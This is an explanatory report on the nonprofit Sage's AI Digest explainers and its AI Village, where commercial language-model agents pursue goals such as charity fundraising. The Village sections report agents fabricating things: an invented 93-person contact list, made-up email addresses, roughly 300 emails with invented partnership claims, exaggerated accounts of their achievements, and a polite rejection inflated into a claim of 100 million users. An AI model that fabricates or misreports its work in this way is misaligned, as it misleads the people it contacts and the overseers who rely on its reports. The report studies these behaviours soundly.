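Sage found most of the respondents to the 2025 survey through its newsletter and Twitter account, so the results give a rough idea of who was following its work. According to Epoch AI, 73 percent said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People with strong views on AI were probably more likely to fill in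 a long survey about it, so the respondents may not be typical subscribers. If they are typical, AI Digest was mainly reaching people who already took AI very seriously.

Respondents also overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did. People can worry about a problem without ranking it first, and a small, well-connected readership could influence a government without widespread public concern. Still, the result suggests that wider public opinion, one part of how Sage aimed to influence governments, hadn't yet moved much.

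Sage doubted that audience figures could capture its influence. It planned to collect anecdotes about how people used its work and weight them by importance. In its hypothetical example, a White House aide mentions a figure from AI Digest to a top official, who then makes an important decision differently. One such event could matter more than a million Reddit views, and a team that chased page views might neglect the readers who mattered most. But Sage also expected the most valuable uses to be brief and hard to detect. A lack of impressive anecdotes would therefore be only weak evidence against the project, and donors would struggle to tell hidden success from failure. Sage said it was uncertain about the approach and asked for feedback.

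Sage wanted its explainers to make readers better at predicting AI, and it could have tested this directly with its existing tools for recording and scoring predictions. It could have asked some people to forecast benchmark results after reading an explainer, then compared their scores with those of people who hadn't read it. Sage doesn't appear to have published a test like this.

About twenty months after starting, Sage acknowledged a weakness in the first step, writing that it had "plausibly historically under-invested" in distribution, partly because its early team was better at making things than at marketing them. This is a serious gap because the plan depends on building a large audience. By then, Sage had begun testing advertisements and contacting organisers of policy training. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute had also shown interest in its help with presenting their work.

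### The 2025 budgets

Sage asked donors to choose among three plans for the year from May 2025.

| Plan | Budget | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | $0.8 million | 2.75 | A new explainer or demonstration every six to eight weeks |
| Growth | $1.5 million | 4.75 | One or two major releases a month |
| Ambitious growth | $2.3 million | 6.75 | Regular releases, and enough staff to cover an intelligence explosion as it happened |

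The marketing budget would range from $10,000 a year in the cheapest plan to $100,000 in the most expensive. Sage strongly preferred at least the middle plan because it had more than 40 further ideas for explainers and too few people to build them. It admitted that the fastest growth would be difficult, since it had struggled to hire in 2024.

An Open Philanthropy grant investigator had told Sage they were sympathetic to funding the cheapest plan, or $100,000 to $200,000 less. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have announced a grant afterwards. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $170,000 for Sage's general support, including a $20,000 advance. Manifund records $97,000 for AI Digest from four regrantors, people the site gives a budget to distribute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said he was giving $100,000 directly, and the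 AI researcher Erik Jenner gave $25,000. Sage also expected $100,000 from the Foresight Institute, which would bring the total to about $492,000, or roughly three-fifths of the cost of the cheapest plan. AI Digest was still publishing in the second half of 2026, so Sage probably had other funding too.

Only some of the donors wanted more explainers. Neel Nanda, a regrantor, praised *How fast is AI improving?* and hoped for a new version, but gave only a token amount until he understood Sage's finances better. Thomas Larsen gave $10,000 and singled out both the METR explainer and the AI Village. Joel Becker, who gave $71,700 of the Manifund money, thought the explainers were well made but was less keen on them because he thought such work was less neglected. He asked Sage to put his first donation towards the Village. Kokotajlo, Jenner and the Foresight Institute were also mainly interested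 in the Village, so about $297,000 of the $492,000 came from donors who mainly wanted to fund it.

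## The AI Village and the disagreement over its purpose

Kokotajlo, a donor to the Village, had also suggested the idea to Sage in August 2024, as he mentions in *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025). According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, he proposed giving 100 AI agents a computer each, letting every agent pursue its own goal and streaming the whole thing. Sage started smaller, with four agents, in April 2025. It put them in a group chat, ran them for about two hours each weekday and told them to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. Two were versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and the others were OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Anyone could watch them online and, at first, talk to them.

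### How the agents work

Each agent is a commercial language model that Sage has connected to a Linux computer with internet access, a Google account and an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith describes a loop that repeats while the Village is running. Sage's server sends the model a prompt containing basic instructions, the current goal, a list of tools, the agent's memory, recent chat messages and the agent's latest actions and reasoning. The model chooses one action, such as clicking at certain coordinates, typing text or posting in the chat. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and includes it in the next prompt.

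A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so after about 40 actions the server prompts the agent to choose what to keep from the session and write it down. The server adds this note to the end of the agent's memory and starts a new session, in which the agent can see its memory but not the old actions and reasoning. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to condense it.

An early event may pass through several of these summaries. Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, points out in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that summarizing preserves conclusions better than the reasons and doubts behind them. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 noted that agents on an AI-only social network were having circular conversations, and it listed the threads to avoid. After it condensed its memory, the list became a warning about "context collapse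 within the simulation".

Errors can also grow as agents pass them on. In October 2025, agents trying to reduce global poverty built a website for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and made a note to mention it in later pitches. Kozobarich recounts that by the end they were claiming Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

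Agents can ask another AI that reads the old chat transcripts, but they first have to realise that something is missing. Binksmith says an agent will sometimes stop recording that it has a Twitter account and never post there again. According to AI Digest (2026), Sage made "Improve your memory!" the agents' goal in May 2026 but didn't let them change the software that causes the problem.

### What the agents achieved

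The first fundraiser brought in $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, or about $8 for each hour an agent ran. Kokotajlo's estimate of the cost of running four agents continuously works out to about $11 per agent per hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work, including setting up the donation page and running a Twitter account. It also drafted a thank-you email to donors, but made up the recipient's address.

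For their next project, the agents had to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. They failed to book a venue in time, but 23 people came to a performance in Dolores Park in San Francisco. During the project, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents believed the list was real, and the group lost more than eight hours.

Sage gave 19 models a total of 16 goals between April and December 2025. Partway through, it stopped viewers from posting in the chat to see what the agents did without help. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the agents then made about $200 selling merchandise, gained 98 subscribers for a newsletter and recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed. These totals are weak evidence of quality. The experiment had no control condition, so the agents couldn't use its results to answer their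 research question. According to AI Digest's timeline, which relies on summaries by Claude, they had needed 126 responses.

The newer models performed better. Claude Opus 4.5 finished 15 matches in a chess tournament, compared with 8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, compared with 8 for Sonnet. OpenAI's o3 had often abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, but GPT-5.2 had not done this by the end of the year.

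Sage also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. It found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did so. This is a minimum, because agents often made false claims without stating that intention. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or the popularity of a game. Only a few dozen arrived, because most of the addresses didn't exist. Agents must now ask Sage before contacting a stranger, and Sage approves only messages that would be of substantial value to the recipient.

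In 2026, Sage repeated the fundraiser with much more capable models, which raised $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, mainly blames a loss of human interest. Viewers gave most of the money in 2025, but in 2026 they couldn't join the chat, and AI agents were no longer a novelty. The agents made several websites and a promotional video, then advertised mostly to other AIs. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

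Sage's rules probably reduced the total too. Kozobarich notes that the agents were not allowed to contact strangers unprompted and were hesitant to open social media accounts, so they couldn't freely copy the outreach of 2025. The agents also spent weeks trying to beat the wrong record. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, they thought the first fundraiser had raised $232 until Binksmith told them the real figure was $1,984. Too much changed between the two years for the amounts to show whether agents got better or worse at raising money.

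In June 2026, the Village had more than 15 agents running four hours each weekday and cost about $10,000 a month in computing and infrastructure. By August it had 27 agents running eight hours a day, or 216 agent-hours daily, compared with 8 when the Village began. If costs rose in proportion to agent-hours, the monthly bill would be roughly $36,000, but Sage doesn't appear to have published a newer figure.

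### Explaining or persuading

In a forum discussion of the first fundraiser, Binksmith said he wanted the Village to show what AI agents could already do in a form that anyone could follow, without having to pay $200 a month for an agent and think of something to ask it. He didn't see it primarily as new research. He also said it wasn't an advocacy project, because Sage wanted to help people form their own view of AI.

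A commenter with long experience of briefing policymakers doubted that this was the best use of Sage's effort. They said that impressive demonstrations of AI agents already existed, and that officials might not see how a charity fundraiser related to AI risk. Given three minutes to make the case for AI safety, the commenter would show examples of AI doing something frightening. They also said they had enough material to show officials but needed more meetings with them, which more emails and more advocates could provide.

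Binksmith replied that some groups should focus on explaining AI accurately, since advocacy makes it harder to give a balanced picture. He also thought an anecdote from the Village might fit well in the commenter's slides. The commenter answered that people with little time have to be persuasive, and that the other side was already relying on persuasion.

The commenter is probably right about a three-minute meeting. But an official who sees only the most alarming examples learns little about how agents usually behave, and may need to know that when writing rules for agents. AI Digest reported that a panel on AI agents had shown congressional staffers a video of the Village, but nobody seems to have published their reactions.

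Viewers might also draw the wrong lesson. One reader of Kokotajlo's pitch warned that people who see a single moment of incompetence will conclude that agents are useless, because they don't picture how fast the technology is improving. The reader added that AI companies would produce plenty of demonstrations themselves once agents became good. Another commenter enjoyed the Village for months but eventually decided that it was doing less good than they had hoped. They thought the agents' failures were so endearing that people rooted for them and came away thinking AI was "mostly harmless".

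Kokotajlo replied that he had never meant the Village to be a frightening demonstration. He said that if it led people to expect slower progress, they might be right. But he was "quite worried" that it made agents look less capable than they were, because companies hadn't trained them to use Sage's software and the agents kept getting in each other's way.

A commenter whom Binksmith addressed as Simeon supported the project but asked Sage to show the agents' darker tendencies as well. He considered raising money for charity unusually benign and suggested goals that many people pursue, such as making as much money as possible. Binksmith liked the idea and said Sage had considered it for the first goal, but had chosen charity because the agents had no bank accounts. He was wary of giving them any, as Gemini had tweeted its own Twitter password the day before.

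Someone from Lighthaven, an event venue, raised a different problem, which was that help from people already interested in AI safety made the result feel fake. This was partly why Lighthaven had turned down the agents' request to hold their event there. Binksmith mostly agreed, and said Sage was experimenting with closing the chat. After Sage closed it, the agents' successes became better evidence of what they could do alone. But judging by the 2026 fundraiser, the change also seems to have reduced the Village's audience, which matters for a project meant to inform the public.

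### Becker's case for science

Becker thought Sage and its donors had misjudged the Village. In his comments on the funding application, he called the Village one of the most interesting scientific projects in AI and complained that everyone was treating it as communications. He wanted to know why AI systems with close to perfect scores on many hard technical tests couldn't run a basic experiment.

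He also thought the Village was not yet doing the science well. He couldn't tell how far to trust Sage's set-up, so a failure might come from the software around a model rather than the model. The sample was also tiny, because each model has one copy in the Village, with one memory, and all the agents influence each other. When every agent believed in o3's contact list, that was one event, not several independent mistakes. If researchers do only one run and see something happen, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for how often it would happen in other runs is 2.5 to 100 percent. If they see it in 10 of 20 separate runs, the interval is about 27 to 73 percent.

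Sage has since tested its set-up by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran on software based on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for coding agents. Over four months, Sage noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. This makes it less likely that Sage's software was badly limiting the models, although Sage gave only a general impression of one pair of agents and no scores.

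The small sample is harder to fix because Sage chose to run one continuous Village instead of many repeated experiments. Binksmith said this was so that people could follow it easily. Sage has done some side experiments, including runs in which a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals. These agents were typically about as effective as the whole group, which suggests that working together helped little. Sage has also opened more than a year of records to researchers, who can now study thousands of hours of behaviour in detail, though all of it comes from the same run.

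Erik Jenner, another donor, hoped the Village would reveal differences in character between models, since they all face the same tasks. Sage has reported that OpenAI's models tend to turn to spreadsheets, Claude models exaggerate their achievements, and Gemini models blame broken software for their own misclicks. But Tekofsky notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded repeated errors in its memory, which may have led it to expect more of them. A copy without those memories might have behaved differently. Patterns that recur across several versions of a model are stronger evidence of character, though those versions also shared a chat with many of the same agents.

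### The $4 million proposal and the risk of helping AI companies

Kokotajlo wanted the Village to serve both science and communication. He argued that most tests give an agent a task that someone has already narrowed, while the Village shows whether agents can turn a vague goal into a workable plan and recruit people to help. He compared it to looking at pictures from successive versions of an image generator, from which people learn more about progress than from a list of scores. Over longer runs, researchers might learn whether some models become manipulative, or whether agents with different goals all start seeking money and status. He also expected the Village to go viral repeatedly and make the public take AI agents seriously.

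Kokotajlo's "wild guess" was that AI safety funders should spend $4 million a year on the Village, out of a total he put at around $100 million. One commenter, who advised the campaign group ControlAI, said 4 percent was "clearly way too much". The commenter argued that AI had plenty of hype and that Kokotajlo's story of how the Village might succeed relied on too many assumptions. In that story, a piece of fiction, the agents end up campaigning for a pause in AI development. The commenter would rather pay human campaigners to do that, and suggested asking them how much they would pay for a demonstration like the Village.

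Kokotajlo said the campaign was only one of many things that might happen. He expected to learn about as much from the Village over the next few years as from METR, whose benchmarks he considered the most important in the field. He didn't feel strongly about the $4 million. He guessed that he would start giving to other projects once the Village had about $400,000 a year for computing, enough to run four agents around the clock. The commenter's test would give a useful estimate of the Village's value to campaigners, but would not measure anything researchers learned from the Village.

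Other critics thought the Village could do harm whatever its budget. A good test of AI abilities gives companies a target. They can run a model on it, see where it fails, adjust its training and run it again, and the cheaper the test is to repeat, the faster they improve. One commenter credited ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with setting off the rapid progress of the past decade or so. Another thought tests of AI capabilities do more harm than good unless their makers keep them away from AI companies, and feared that a successful Village would inspire less careful imitators.

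Kokotajlo admitted that this was his main concern. He asked his critics whether he should instead try to suppress information about what AI can do, or urge companies to keep quiet about it. He thought the best remaining hope was for people outside the companies to understand what was happening and demand a slower, more accountable approach. The critic answered that sharing existing knowledge is different from building a tool that companies can use repeatedly to improve their models.

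That distinction is sound, but it applies only weakly to the Village as Sage has run it. A goal can take weeks and often has no agreed score, and nobody can restart the Village from the same point to see whether a new model does better. Becker doubted its value as science for much the same reasons. If Sage ran many short, repeatable trials, Becker would have better evidence and companies would have a better target. The critic was likewise more worried about the larger versions Kokotajlo imagined than about the existing one.

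As a precaution, Sage reviews each request for the *AI Village dataset* by hand and requires users to agree not to train AI systems on the data without written permission. But anyone can replay the agents' work on the website, so a company could still study their mistakes.

A critic in another thread argued that the Village will either fail to bring out what agents can do, which would falsely reassure people, or succeed, which would help companies build stronger agents. These are the two main worries about the Village, and both could come true to some degree. Still, companies already test their own agents in private, so the public probably has more to learn from the Village than the companies do.

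### Less time for explainers

The Village soon took up much of the small Sage team's time. In June 2025, Sage expected Zak Miller, who built its explainers, to spend most of the next few months on the Village. AI Digest told donors that its output would be more continuous, with fewer distinct releases, because staff were now expanding the Village and reporting on it. Running the Village around the clock would cost $500,000 a year on top of any of its three budgets.

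Several donors encouraged the shift by giving mainly because of the Village, though the larger grant Sage hoped to get from Open Philanthropy would have supported AI Digest as a whole. Becker didn't make his earmark legally binding because he wanted the team to be able to use its own judgement. He thought a lack of staff time was one reason the Village wasn't producing better science.

Kokotajlo had expected his $100,000 to extend the Village from two hours a day to about eight. Sage extended it to three hours in July 2025 and four in October, and increased the number of agents from four to eleven by its review of the year. The added agents also gave the staff more to read and explain. The project's blog, AI Village, published at least twelve posts between late August 2025 and early July 2026. Tekofsky wrote nine of the posts, as well as AI Digest's explainers.
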